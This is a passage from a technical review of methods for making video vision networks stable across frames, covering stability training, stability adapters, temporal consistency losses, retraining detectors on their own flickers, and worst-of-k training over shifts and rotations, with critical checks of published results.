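The penalties that Gu and colleagues tested came from research on attacks, but an older method, stability training, was motivated by natural changes. It penalises differences between a network's outputs for two nearly identical images. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, illustrate the problem with two neighbouring video frames that look identical. A strong classifier gives "fox" a score of 27% on one and 63% on the other, so an application that accepts only scores above 50% would find the fox in only one of them.

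### Random noise as a stand-in for natural change

The loss has two parts:

$$L(x,x';\theta)=L_0(x;\theta)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

Here x is a clean image, x′ is a noisy copy of it, L₀ is the ordinary loss, D measures the distance between the outputs for the two images, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of x produces x′.

Zheng and colleagues chose noise, although it looks nothing like a camera movement, because training on one kind of change, such as compression, did not protect a network against other kinds. Noise shifts pixel values slightly in every direction, so they hoped it would make the network's output less sensitive to small changes in general.

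Stability training applies the ordinary loss only to the clean image. For the noisy copy, the network only has to give an output similar to the one it gives for the original. Zheng and colleagues also tried data augmentation, which trains on the noisy copies as if they were normal examples. This lowered the network's score on a task described below from 7,312 to 6,300 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), and to 5,065 with 0.2. The comparison with stability training is a little uneven, because augmentation gives noisy images full weight, while the penalty on output differences had a weight of 0.1 in at least one of the stabilised networks.

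For classifiers, the paper names the KL divergence as the distance D, but the formula it prints is a cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_j P(y_j\mid x)\,\log P(y_j\mid x')$$

KL divergence and cross-entropy differ when the predictions agree. If a network gives "fox" 0.9 and "sheep" 0.1 on both images, the KL divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is 0.33. If it gives 0.99 and 0.01 on both, the cross-entropy falls to 0.06. The printed penalty therefore also rewards confidence, whereas the logit penalties in the previous section discouraged it.

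Zheng and colleagues tested stability training on Inception, a convolutional network from Google, in three tasks. The first was to recognise altered copies of a picture by measuring the distance between the network's internal descriptions of the picture and the possible copy. They used 650,000 pictures from Google Image Search with altered copies, and 900,000 pairs of different pictures. With the distance threshold set so that 98% of reported matches were correct, stability training raised the share of compressed copies found by 3.0 percentage points. For shrunken copies, the gain was 1.0 percentage point with 99.5% of reported matches correct.

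In the ranking task, the network judged which of two images was more similar to a third. The score was the number of triplets ranked correctly minus the number ranked incorrectly, counting only triplets with an image among the 30 closest results.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,312 | 7,368 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 |
| Shrunken | 7,160 | 7,172 |
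| Cropped | 7,298 | 7,322 |

Stability training improved every score, but it didn't always reduce the drop in score when images were altered. Compression lowered the ordinary network's score by 26 points and the stabilised network's by only 8. Cropping lowered the ordinary network's score by 14 points and the stabilised network's by 46, because stability training raised the score on the original images more than the score on the crops. Of these alterations, cropping is the most similar to a camera movement.

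On ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed on the original photographs (77.8% before and 77.9% after) or at JPEG quality 50 (75.1% and 75.7%). At quality 10, it rose from 61.1% to 67.9%. Such heavy compression visibly damages the image, whereas flicker occurs between frames that look alike.

The paper does not test its method on video, although its fox example uses video frames. Correlations later reported by Gu and colleagues suggest that noise is a worse substitute for neighbouring frames than small shifts are.

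### Sampling instead of searching

Adversarial training searches for a harmful change, while stability training picks one at random. The table compares the computation each method uses in one training step, measured in forward passes as before.

| Step | Adversarial training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the image | Follow the gradient for ten steps to raise the loss | Add random noise once |
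| Limit the change | Return each pixel value to its permitted range | Choose the standard deviation of the noise |
| Compute the loss | Ordinary loss on the altered image | Ordinary loss on the original, plus the distance between the two outputs |
| Update all the weights | One backward pass | A backward pass through both copies |
| Total computation | 33 units | 6 units |

Zheng and colleagues reduced the computation further by training the network normally first, then applying the penalty only while fine-tuning its last layers. TRADES uses the same kind of two-part loss but searches for the altered image that changes the output most, so it is close to a worst-case version of stability training.

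A short calculation shows how much weaker a random change is. Let g be the gradient of one output score with respect to the n pixel values. A sufficiently small change δ alters the score by g·δ. Noise with standard deviation σ and a search with limit ε then typically move the score by

$$\sigma\,\|g\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

If all 3,072 values of a small picture matter equally, and the noise's standard deviation σ equals the search's limit ε on the change to each value, the search moves the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as the noise does. Stability training with random noise therefore lowers a network's average sensitivity but may leave a few very sensitive directions. Such directions would be a serious weakness against an attacker, and they may matter for video too, because the pixels along a moving edge change together, unlike independent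 noise.

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with data augmentation on 200 ImageNet classes, using noise and other image alterations. When they trained and tested with Gaussian noise, the best network trained with augmentation outperformed stability training only near the noise level for which they had selected it. Badly chosen augmentation settings severely reduced performance, while stability training was much less sensitive to its settings.

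For rotations and crops, Laermann and colleagues also changed the distance measure, averaging the KL divergence in both directions. The KL divergence treats one image as the reference, which makes sense for a clean picture and its noisy copy, but two rotated versions have equal standing. The same applies to neighbouring frames, since either could be the blurred one.

### Adapters with a memory

Stability training changes how a network responds to single images. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, leave the network's weights frozen and insert small trainable modules, called stability adapters, that remember earlier frames. They can be added to the final output and to layers inside the network. The simplest adapter is a running average:

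$$\tilde z_t=\beta z_t+(1-\beta)\,\tilde z_{t-1}$$

The value zₜ comes from the current frame, and the adapter passes on the smoothed value z̃ₜ. A lower β removes more flicker but slows the response to real changes. If β is 0.2 and the true value jumps from 0 to 1, the adapter gives 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49 over the next three frames, which take a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second.

Dutson and colleagues therefore add a controller, a small network that compares the current frame and its features with the previous ones and sets a separate β for each value. It can keep old values where only noise has changed and use new ones where an object has moved. The most elaborate version also uses stored values from neighbouring positions, so a stored feature can follow a moving object. The adapters use only current and past frames, so they are suitable for live video.

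For a clip of τ frames, the training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\delta(\hat y_t,y_t)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\delta(\hat y_t,\hat y_{t+1})$$

Here ŷₜ is the output for frame t, yₜ is the correct output, δ is a distance and λ is the weight given to stability. The program damages the input frames at random but leaves the correct outputs unchanged, so the first sum covers both accuracy and robustness. The second sum penalises every change in the output, including correct changes.

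The loss averages over random damage and does not search for the worst case. Dutson and colleagues focus on cameras in the field, where the usual problems are rain, sensor noise and compression, and they note that natural corruptions have received less attention than attacks. Much of this damage changes from frame to frame, so recent frames often contain what the current one has lost. An attacker, however, could corrupt every frame of a clip and leave nothing useful in the memory.

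One test used attacks on a network that distinguishes people from other objects. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 88.8% with adapters. But the attacker didn't know about the adapters, which had been trained on the same type of attack, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform against a better-informed attacker.

### When a constant output has the lowest loss

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the nearest object over eight frames. The true distance is 10 metres, except in one middle frame, when a bird flies past at 6 metres. A correct output drops by 4 and then rises by 4, so its loss is 8λ. An output of 10 metres throughout is wrong by 4 metres in the bird's frame, so its loss is 4. The constant output therefore has the lower loss whenever λ is greater than 1/2, even though it misses the bird.

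Suppose a car pulls in at 6 metres after the first frame and stays there. Reporting it adds 4λ to the loss, while ignoring it adds 4 in each of seven frames, or 28 in total. The constant output gives the lower loss only if λ is above 7.

These examples correspond to two limits that Dutson and colleagues prove for any distance based on a norm. If λ is below 1/2, the correct outputs have the lowest loss. The proof corrects one wrong prediction at a time. Correcting a prediction that is off by h lowers the first sum by h and changes the differences from the two neighbouring outputs by at most h each. The stability penalty therefore rises by at most 2λh, which is less than h. If λ is above τ − 1, repeating the first output on every frame has the lowest loss. Between the limits, the result depends on how long a change lasts. Reporting a change that lasts n frames and then reverses lowers the loss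 only if λ is below n/2.

Dutson and colleagues trained on eight-frame clips and confirmed the upper limit by setting λ to 8, which gave nearly constant outputs. They recommend λ below 1/2.

The effect of the penalty also depends on how it measures the difference between outputs. Squared differences penalise one large jump more than two small ones with the same total, so a network can always lower its total loss by delaying part of its response to a sudden change. In the example with the car, if λ is 0.2 and the other outputs are correct, the output with the lowest total loss for the first frame with the car is 6.6 metres, not the correct 6 metres, even if the network is able to output the correct value.

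The lower limit also guarantees less than it may seem to, because it describes a network that can reach the correct outputs. Real networks are often unsure. Suppose a network sees what may be a bird in a single frame, and the probability that the bird is real is q. Reporting it has the lower expected loss only if

$$q>\tfrac12+\lambda$$

With λ = 0.2, the network has to be 70% sure that a car is present before it reports one that appears only briefly, and with λ = 0.4 it has to be 90% sure. For a car that will stay, the thresholds are 58% and 64% if the next frame shows for certain whether the car is there. A safe value of λ can therefore still suppress brief events, which matters if the system has to react to them.

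Stability training avoids much of this problem because it compares two versions of the same photograph, so it doesn't reward the network for giving the same answer before and after a real change. The ordinary loss also penalises a constant answer. The remaining risk is that strong noise hides a small but important detail, such as a distant traffic light, and teaches the network to ignore it.

### Results by task

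In the table below, PSNR measures in decibels how closely a picture matches a reference, and higher is better. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. Instability is the average change between consecutive outputs, and its scale differs between tasks. For segmentation, which labels every pixel, instability is the share of pixels whose label changes.

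| Task and input | Quality without adapters | With adapters | Instability without adapters | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail enhancement, heavy JPEG compression | 24.9 dB | 26.5 dB | 42.1 | 23.6 |
| Noise removal, heavy JPEG compression | 29.0 dB | 32.2 dB | 39.7 | 20.5 |
| Noise removal, one frame in ten blank | 33.4 dB | 27.3 dB | 113.5 | 20.6 |
| Depth, heavy JPEG compression | 5.7% error | 6.5% error | 7.3 | 4.9 |
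| Segmentation, undamaged video | 0.406 mIoU | 0.411 mIoU | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Segmentation, heavy JPEG compression | 0.109 mIoU | 0.337 mIoU | 21.6% | 6.6% |

Instability fell in every row. But the measure also counts real changes, so an output that never changed would score best, and the instability figures are meaningful only alongside the quality figures. Dutson and colleagues write that the adapters preserved or improved quality, and that the only notable exception was noise removal with blank frames. But the depth error also rose for three of the five kinds of damage, by 10% to 19% of its previous value.

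Without adapters, the network does well on nine frames out of ten and fails on the tenth, which is blank, but its average PSNR is still high. The adapters fill in the blank frame from memory, which improves worst-frame quality but lowers the average. That trade-off might be acceptable in a system that must never lose track of an object.

Part of the improvement on damaged video comes from training on the damage, which the original network had not done. An experiment with artificial rain, using only two scenes, separates this effect from that of the adapters. The original noise-removal network reached 21.4 dB, and adding adapters raised this to 28.6 dB. Retraining the whole network on rain, without adapters, gave 32.2 dB but left instability at 70.8. Combining the two gave 32.6 dB and reduced instability to 58.3. In this case, retraining improved quality more than the adapters did, while the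 adapters mainly reduced instability.

Comparing the adapters with simple averaging avoids this problem. On undamaged video, averaging the enhancement network's outputs with β = 0.6 gave an instability of 21.8 and a PSNR of 29.3 dB. The best adapters, which have a controller and draw on neighbouring positions, reached a similar instability of 22.3 with a PSNR of 31.0 dB. Adapters with only a controller reached 21.8 and 29.9 dB, so most of the PSNR gain over averaging came from the neighbouring positions. Adapters that learned constant values of β, without a controller, did only slightly better than the fixed average.

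Most of these videos ran at 240 frames per second, so little changed from one frame to the next. At that rate, adapters trained with λ = 0.4 cut the instability of noise removal by 28% and raised PSNR by about 0.5 dB. On another collection, at 24 frames per second, which is much closer to the rate of ordinary cameras, the same λ cut instability by about 14% and lowered PSNR by 0.6 dB. The noise levels also differed, but Dutson and colleagues attribute the weaker result mainly to the larger movements between frames.

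### Training on real pairs of frames

Several papers from 2026 apply a consistency loss to actual neighbouring frames, where real changes occur. *Time2General* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) labels every pixel of driving videos and penalises changes in the prediction only where the true label stays the same. A car entering the picture therefore adds no penalty at the pixels it covers. The method needs labels for several frames of each training clip. It also varies the time between training frames so that the network doesn't adapt to one frame rate.

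Chen and colleagues trained their system on one set of street videos and tested it on another with artificial fog. Its accuracy (mIoU) was 49.3%, compared with 46.8% for the best earlier method, and its consistency score over eight frames was 80.4%, compared with 75.0%. The system also has a new memory component and a frozen image network, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the loss.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (2026) reports accuracy on labelled frames and a consistency score that needs no labels. The score measures the overlap between the current prediction and the previous prediction shifted by the estimated pixel motion.

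In medical video, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Temporal Coherence into 2D Networks for Transrectal Ultrasound Prostate Video Segmentation*, train a single-frame network to outline the prostate. They use unlabelled neighbouring frames and correct for motion before comparing predictions. To reduce the influence of unreliable areas, they weight each pixel by

$$M=\exp\big(-|I_t-\tilde I_{t-1}|\big)$$

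where Iₜ is the brightness in the current frame and Ĩₜ₋₁ is the brightness in the previous frame after motion correction. They describe the weight as close to zero in unstable areas. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, though, it cannot fall below 0.37, and badly matched pixels keep more than a third of their influence.

On colonoscopy video, adding this loss to the rest of their method raised the Dice score, another measure of overlap, from 0.735 to 0.746. Kim and colleagues also claim better temporal consistency, but their tables report only accuracy, and their evidence for less flicker is a set of example pictures. *Learn Temporal Consistency For Robust Satellite Video Detector* (Guo, Li and Gu, 2026) penalises differences between the features of the same object in consecutive satellite frames. Its detector reached a mean average precision of 47.7%, 4.8 points above the baseline. The detector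 also combines information from several frames, and mean average precision doesn't measure flicker.

Another way to protect real changes is to penalise the difference between the change in the output and the change in the correct answer. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) adds this loss to a system that compresses and reconstructs video. The loss reduced both flicker and reconstruction error, so the reduction in flicker did not come from blurring the picture.

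The same idea can fail when a network builds up its answer over time. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Frozen History*, study networks that turn small video-game frames into large ones. The renderer shifts its sampling points slightly in each frame, so the network can add detail even when the scene is still. Their loss is

$$\sum_t\|\hat y_t-y_t\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_t\|\Delta\hat y_t-\Delta y_t\|_1$$

where Δ is the change from the previous frame after correction for motion. In a still scene, the correct picture does not change. Copying the previous output therefore costs nothing in the second sum, even if that output is blurred, while adding detail does cost something.

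The loss squares errors but not changes between frames, so correcting a small error may not lower the loss. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, both terms are averages over pixels, λ is 0.25 and ten frames remain. Correcting an error of size e reduces the error term by 10e² but adds 0.25e to the change penalty, so the total loss falls only if e is above 0.025, or about six of 255 brightness levels. If both terms used absolute differences, as a one-dimensional version of Dutson and colleagues' loss does, the correction would reduce the error term by 10e and always lower the total loss.

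Yu and Zhao's experiments show that stability measures can mislead. As they raised λ from 0 to 1, flicker in a still scene fell from 0.77 to 0.086 brightness levels. The typical share of new information in each output fell from 3.4% to about one part in a million, so the network was almost entirely copying its old picture. Overall PSNR fell from 29.75 to 28.96 dB and a measure of perceived quality in still scenes fell from 7.64 to 6.70, while a measure that compares changes over time improved. At λ = 0.25, PSNR was 0.86 dB lower on still frames and 0.24 dB lower on moving ones. Yu and Zhao chose λ = 0.05, which lowered PSNR by 0.19 dB on still frames with no measurable loss on moving ones.

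## Retraining detectors on their own flickers

A consistency penalty pulls two outputs together but doesn't identify which is right. For object detectors, the surrounding frames often show this. If a detector finds a face in one frame but nothing at the same place just before or after, the detection was probably a mistake. If it finds a face in every frame except one, it probably missed the face there.

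In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018), Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues collected a detector's flickers from unlabelled video, guessed the correct labels from the neighbouring frames and retrained the detector on these examples. Shankar and colleagues call the technique "reminiscent of adversarially robust training". Both methods find inputs that a network gets wrong and train it on them, but here the inputs come from ordinary video.

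### From a flicker to a label

The method relies on false alarms that disappear quickly. A detector can mistake a hand for a face for a moment, but a slight movement usually ends the false alarm. Jin and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples, many of which stop working after a tiny change to the image. They claim only that brief detections are usually false alarms, not that most false alarms are brief.

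For faces, they gathered 101 sitcom videos, a feature film and 89 YouTube videos of debates, orchestras and similar scenes. For pedestrians, they used 40 YouTube videos filmed from cars or on walks, about half an hour each. Their program then takes these steps:

1. Run a trained detector on every frame and keep the detections with a confidence above 0.8.
2. For each detection, search the five frames before and the five after for the patch that looks most like the contents of the box. The search area is the box enlarged by 100 pixels. Reject matches with a similarity below 0.5, because something may have hidden the object.
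3. Measure how much each matched patch overlaps with the detections in its frame. The overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.
4. If the overlap never reaches 0.2, mark the original detection as a hard negative, meaning a piece of background that the detector mistakes for an object. Otherwise, treat it as a real object.
5. Keep only frames that contain at least one detection of each kind.

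The overlap rule is lenient. A box has to be off by two thirds of its width before the overlap falls below 0.2.

In the opposite case, the program links detections into tracks and looks for a single frame in which the detector lost the object. This gives a hard positive, an object the detector should have found. Such a miss can affect more than one frame of a system's output because, as *Albireo* explains, a tracker may drop the object and then wait for several new detections before showing it again.

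Finding these errors by hand would be slow because they are rare. Jin and colleagues put the typical rate at about one false alarm per 1,000 images. In a later experiment with dogs, their program searched 1,296,000 frames and kept 2,611, or about one in 500.

### How often the guessed labels are right

Jin and colleagues inspected 511 of the isolated face detections and found 453 false alarms (88.65%), 16 real faces and 42 unclear cases. Of 328 isolated pedestrian detections, 244 were false alarms, 63 were apparently real people and 21 were unclear. The paper gives the share of false alarms among pedestrian detections as 74.48%, but these counts give 74.39%. The hard positives were more reliable, with 94.46% correct for faces and 83.13% for pedestrians.

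Almost a fifth of the supposed pedestrian errors were therefore people. The confidence threshold may explain why. Suppose a distant pedestrian scores 0.75 in ten frames and 0.82 in the frame between them. Only the 0.82 counts as a detection, so it looks isolated and becomes a hard negative. Retraining then teaches the detector to give this person a lower score. The flicker disappears because the detector now misses the person in all eleven frames.

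Persistent false alarms cause the opposite problem. If a detector mistakes a statue for a pedestrian in every frame, the program treats the statue as a real object and trains on it. *Watch and Learn* (2015), which describes an earlier system for learning from video, also removes detections that don't fit a smooth movement, and it adds a check for confident false alarms using different image features that are unlikely to lead to the same mistakes. *Self-Learning Camera* (2014) already used false alarms found by tracking as hard negatives. It reports that these were essential for updating the detector, but that difficult examples with wrong labels can make the detector worse.

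### Results for pedestrians and faces

During training, a detector such as Faster R-CNN learns from many regions of each image. Regions that overlap well with an annotated box count as objects, and others count as background. Jin and colleagues first took the objects from a labelled image and forced the detector to use hard negatives from a video frame, but this brought no improvement. They got better results by treating the video frame as another annotated image, with boxes only around the detections that the program had accepted. The false alarm has no box, so it automatically counts as background.

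If D is the labelled data, θ₀ the original detector's weights and M(θ₀) the set of frames mined with it, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L(\theta,x,y)\;+\sum_{(x,\hat y)\in M(\theta_0)}L(\theta,x,\hat y)$$

where ŷ stands for the guessed labels. The mined set stays the same while θ changes.

The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN. Caltech consists of street videos filmed from a car. Its log-average miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector misses, averaged over several false-alarm rates, so lower is better. WIDER Face consists of photographs at three levels of difficulty, and higher average precision is better.

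| Training | Caltech, miss rate | WIDER, easy | WIDER, medium | WIDER, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 23.83% | 90.7 | 85.0 | 49.2 |
| Longer training, no video | 22.4% | 91.0 | 85.2 | 49.3 |
| Video frames, flickers labelled as objects | Slightly better than original | 82.9 | 79.0 | 43.4 |
| Hard negatives | 18.78% | 90.9 | 85.3 | 49.4 |
| Hard positives | 19.44% | 92.1 | 86.4 | 49.2 |
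| Both | 18.72% | 92.1 | 86.4 | 49.7 |

On Caltech, training on hard negatives lowered the miss rate by 5.05 points. Longer training alone accounts for 1.4 of those points, so the hard negatives account for about 3.6. Adding hard positives made almost no further difference.

For faces, training with hard negatives was no better than training for longer. Correct labels still mattered, because average precision on the easy photographs fell by eight points when the flickers in the same frames were labelled as faces. Hard positives added about one point on the easy and medium photographs but did not help on the hard ones, although the paper's text reports a gain on all three levels. The comparison is also uncertain because Jin and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps with hard positives but only 50,000 with hard negatives, so a single longer-training control can't match both.

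They also tried a stronger pedestrian detector, SDS-RCNN. Training it on hard negatives helped only at settings that allow very few false alarms, and reduced recall, the share of pedestrians it found. Hard positives alone gave the best miss rate, 8.71%, and adding hard negatives raised it to 9.12%. SDS-RCNN produced hard negatives in only 2,191 frames, compared with 14,967 for Faster R-CNN. A detector that makes fewer false alarms may well have a higher share of real people among its isolated detections, which would explain the loss of recall.

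Results elsewhere were mixed. Hard negatives raised average precision from 25.3 to 26.4 for dogs and from 33.2 to 33.7 for trains. Retraining did not consistently improve results on FDDB, another collection of face photographs, possibly because the new video frames looked too different from the test pictures. RetinaNet, a detector whose loss gives extra weight to difficult regions, became slightly worse at finding faces. Jin and colleagues suspect that this weighting magnified the effect of the few wrong labels.

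### Later uses of flicker

Much of the same group tested how much the corrected labels add to ordinary self-training, in which a detector learns from its own confident detections. They adapted a face detector to surveillance video and a daytime pedestrian detector to night and bad weather (RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019, *Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training*). They used tracks to fill in missed objects and remove isolated detections.

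| Labels for the new video | Faces, average precision | Pedestrians, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 15.66 | 15.21 |
| Confident detections | 17.29 | 26.16 |
| Only objects that the tracker recovered | 11.73 | 26.28 |
| Confident detections corrected by tracking | 17.31 | 27.11 |
| The same with soft labels, best setting | 20.80 | 28.59 |

Correcting the flickers added nothing measurable for faces and about one point for pedestrians. Most of the improvement for pedestrians came from the confident detections. This doesn't contradict the Caltech result, since training on even easy detections from a new setting can improve a detector a lot.

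Soft labels helped more. Instead of demanding a confidence of 1 for every guessed object, RoyChowdhury and colleagues set the target to

$$\tilde y=\lambda s+(1-\lambda)$$

where s is the original detector's confidence, or a fixed threshold if only the tracker found the object. With λ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, a recovered face gets a target of 0.65. A wrong guess therefore does less damage, and the gain of 3.5 points for faces suggests that wrong labels had been a serious problem.

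The largest reported gain comes from a single street camera. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes a check that flags an object if it appears, disappears and reappears within a set time. The researchers inspected 50 flagged cases and found an error in every one, 48 of them in the detector's output. Their system fills a gap by estimating the missing box from nearby frames. Retraining on 750 flickering and 250 random frames, with no human labels, raised mean average precision from 34.4 to 49.9 on video from another day. But the original detector was trained on still photographs, so part of the gain may come from training on footage of that street. Retraining on 1,000 random frames would have shown how much the flickers contributed.

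The check needs a high enough frame rate. Kang and colleagues didn't use it on a driving dataset with two frames per second, where real objects can come and go between frames.

Flickers can also show which frames are worth labelling by hand. This avoids wrong guesses but takes annotators' time. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019) follows detections forwards and backwards to estimate which are false alarms and where the detector missed an object. Kang and colleagues combined their flicker check with two others and reached a mean average precision of 62 with 40% fewer labels than random selection needed. Such checks also catch a detector's high-confidence errors, which the usual method of labelling the most uncertain frames would overlook.

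Recent work on learning from video uses temporal information more often to clean up automatic labels than to collect errors. *FATE* (2026), which is about cameras that record changes in brightness, discards objects tracked for less than about 0.3 seconds. *VVitCutLER* (2026) makes automatic labels more stable by comparing regions across frames. *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (Aydemir, Güney and Xie, 2026) trains a separate network to choose, in each frame, the most reliable of several trackers that follow single points through a video.

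*Sparse3DTrack* (2026) addresses a weakness that also affects Jin and colleagues' method. If the automatic labels omit a real object, training treats it as background and penalises the detector for finding it. *Sparse3DTrack* reduces this penalty wherever an unlabelled object is likely, which might have protected some of the recall that SDS-RCNN lost.

### Why this worked better than worst-frame training

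Worst-frame fine-tuning cut a classifier's accuracy by more than half, while retraining on flickers usually helped or did little harm. This may be because worst-frame training searches for errors again at every step, which gives wrong labels more influence as the network improves. Jin and colleagues searched only once, so wrong labels couldn't become a larger share of the training set.

However, repeated selection isn't always harmful. On Caltech, Jin and colleagues also used online hard example mining, which at each training step picks the regions with the highest loss. The miss rate still fell, although about a fifth of the supposed false alarms were real people. On WIDER Face the same technique lowered performance, so they left it out.

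The ordinary labelled data is a more likely explanation. On Caltech, Jin and colleagues added 14,967 frames with mined hard negatives to 128,419 labelled images, so about nine in ten images had human labels. Worst-frame training had no ordinary examples to balance the hardest frames. The labelled images don't have to be in the majority, though, since SDS-RCNN did best with 177,563 mined frames and only 42,782 labelled ones.

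The face results of RoyChowdhury and colleagues also suggest that easy examples matter. Their face detector got worse when they retrained it on the original labelled photographs and only those faces that the tracker had recovered. But the recovered faces came from frames with many other faces that had no box, and training treated these as background, which may also explain the drop. The pedestrian detector did not get worse when retrained the same way.

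Jin and colleagues also started with a detector that could already do its task, while the worst-frame network probably had to learn 30 new classes at the same time. To separate these explanations, researchers could train an already fine-tuned classifier on batches with one worst frame in ten, choosing those frames once in one run and at every step in another.

The two results can't be compared directly until someone does this. Jin and colleagues trained detectors for one kind of object on partly guessed labels and measured how many objects the detectors found. Shankar and colleagues trained a classifier for 30 classes on human labels and measured its worst-frame accuracy.

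Jin and colleagues did not measure flicker after retraining, and better detection doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for 100 frames and the original detector never finds her. If the retrained detector finds her in 50 scattered frames, its miss rate falls but its output now flickers. Training on hard negatives probably removes some brief false alarms, and training on hard positives probably removes some single-frame misses. The Caltech test videos have annotated boxes, so researchers could count both kinds of error before and after retraining and report recall alongside the counts.

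## Worst-case training over shifts, rotations and viewpoints

Collecting a detector's flickers takes hours of video, and worst-frame training also needs labels for the neighbouring frames. When only single photographs are available, a program can generate some of the changes a moving camera would have caused, and training can use the worst of them. The simplest method is to shift and rotate the photograph. More elaborate methods train a generator on examples of a natural change, or build a 3D model of the object and render it from other camera positions.

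### The worst of ten random changes

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe each change with three numbers, an angle θ and a shift of δu pixels sideways and δv pixels up or down. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

$$\big(u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\;\; u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v\big)$$

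They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of roughly a tenth of the picture's size, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. In their most thorough search, they tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 per picture. Using this search in training would take 777 units of computation by the measure used earlier, about 260 times as much as an ordinary step.

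They therefore trained with worst-of-k, a search that takes less computation, and set k to 10. For each picture, the program draws ten random combinations from the allowed range, runs the ten altered pictures through the network and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes 12 units, four times as many as an ordinary step. Engstrom and colleagues put the factor at about six, apparently because they assume a backward pass takes no more computation than a forward pass.

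Following the gradient worked badly in practice, even though the loss changes smoothly with the angle and the shifts. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks after each kind of search, so lower accuracy means a better search.

| Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Ten random guesses | 20.1% | 47.8% |
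| All 775 combinations | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift lowered accuracy far more than 200 gradient steps, with about a sixtieth of the computation. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. This hardly matters in pixel attacks, because the peaks that Mądry and colleagues reached from different starting points were about equally high. A pixel search on CIFAR-10 also has 3,072 directions in which to leave a low peak, compared with three for a search over angle and shift. Some of the peaks may come from the difference between odd and even shifts that Azulay and Weiss described.

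### A maximum that did not ruin the network

The next table compares four kinds of training. "Worst" means accuracy under the most harmful of the 775 combinations, and "worst shift" is the same measure without rotations. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues did not test a network trained on pixel attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10: original | Worst | ImageNet: original | Worst | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
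| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes | 80.2% | 6.0% | – | – | – |
| Random shifts and rotations | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% | 45.7% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% | 61.2% |

Worst-of-ten training lowered original accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and did not lower it on ImageNet. Worst-frame fine-tuning had lowered it by 44.6 points, so training on the worst example does not by itself cause such a large drop. A shifted or rotated copy nearly always keeps its correct label and shows the object clearly, but not every frame in an unreviewed window does. The comparison therefore gives some support to the explanations based on the training windows, although the learning rate and much else also differed.

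Worst-case training's advantage on ImageNet over training with random changes may be smaller than it looks, because the random-change network may have been a weak baseline. It was ten points less accurate than the worst-case network on unaltered photographs, even though neither method trains on them. There is no obvious reason why choosing the worst of ten changes would cause this difference.

Adversarial training on pixel changes gave almost no protection. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under the worst combination of shift and rotation from 26.0% to 1.2%. On CIFAR-10 with shifts alone, the adversarially trained network classified 59.0% of pictures correctly under the worst shift, compared with 66.2% for the ordinary network. Of the pictures each network classified correctly before the shift, the adversarially trained one still got 74% right and the ordinary one 71%. Networks trained on pixel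 attacks showed much the same pattern on video.

The last column matters most for video, because a camera rarely rolls 30 degrees in a third of a second. Worst-of-ten training raised accuracy under the worst shift by less than one point on ImageNet. Nearly all its benefit came from rotations, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 61.1%. Ordinary training already includes random crops, which train a network to handle shifts, and without them accuracy under the worst shift was only 45.2%. The ImageNet test also moved images in steps of 12 pixels, so it could not detect the one-pixel failures that Azulay and Weiss found.

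Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several randomly altered copies of each picture at test time and use the most frequent answer. Combined with worst-of-ten training, this voting raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 52.8% to 56.5% and lowered original accuracy from 76.1% to 74.9%. On live video, voting would need more computation but, unlike averaging over frames, would not slow the response to a real change.

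*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) uses a training penalty based on worst-case rotations and shifts, much as TRADES does for pixel changes. It compares this approach with networks whose architecture makes them invariant to these transformations, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It concludes that the penalty is enough to improve both accuracy and spatial robustness.

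### What a flat picture cannot imitate

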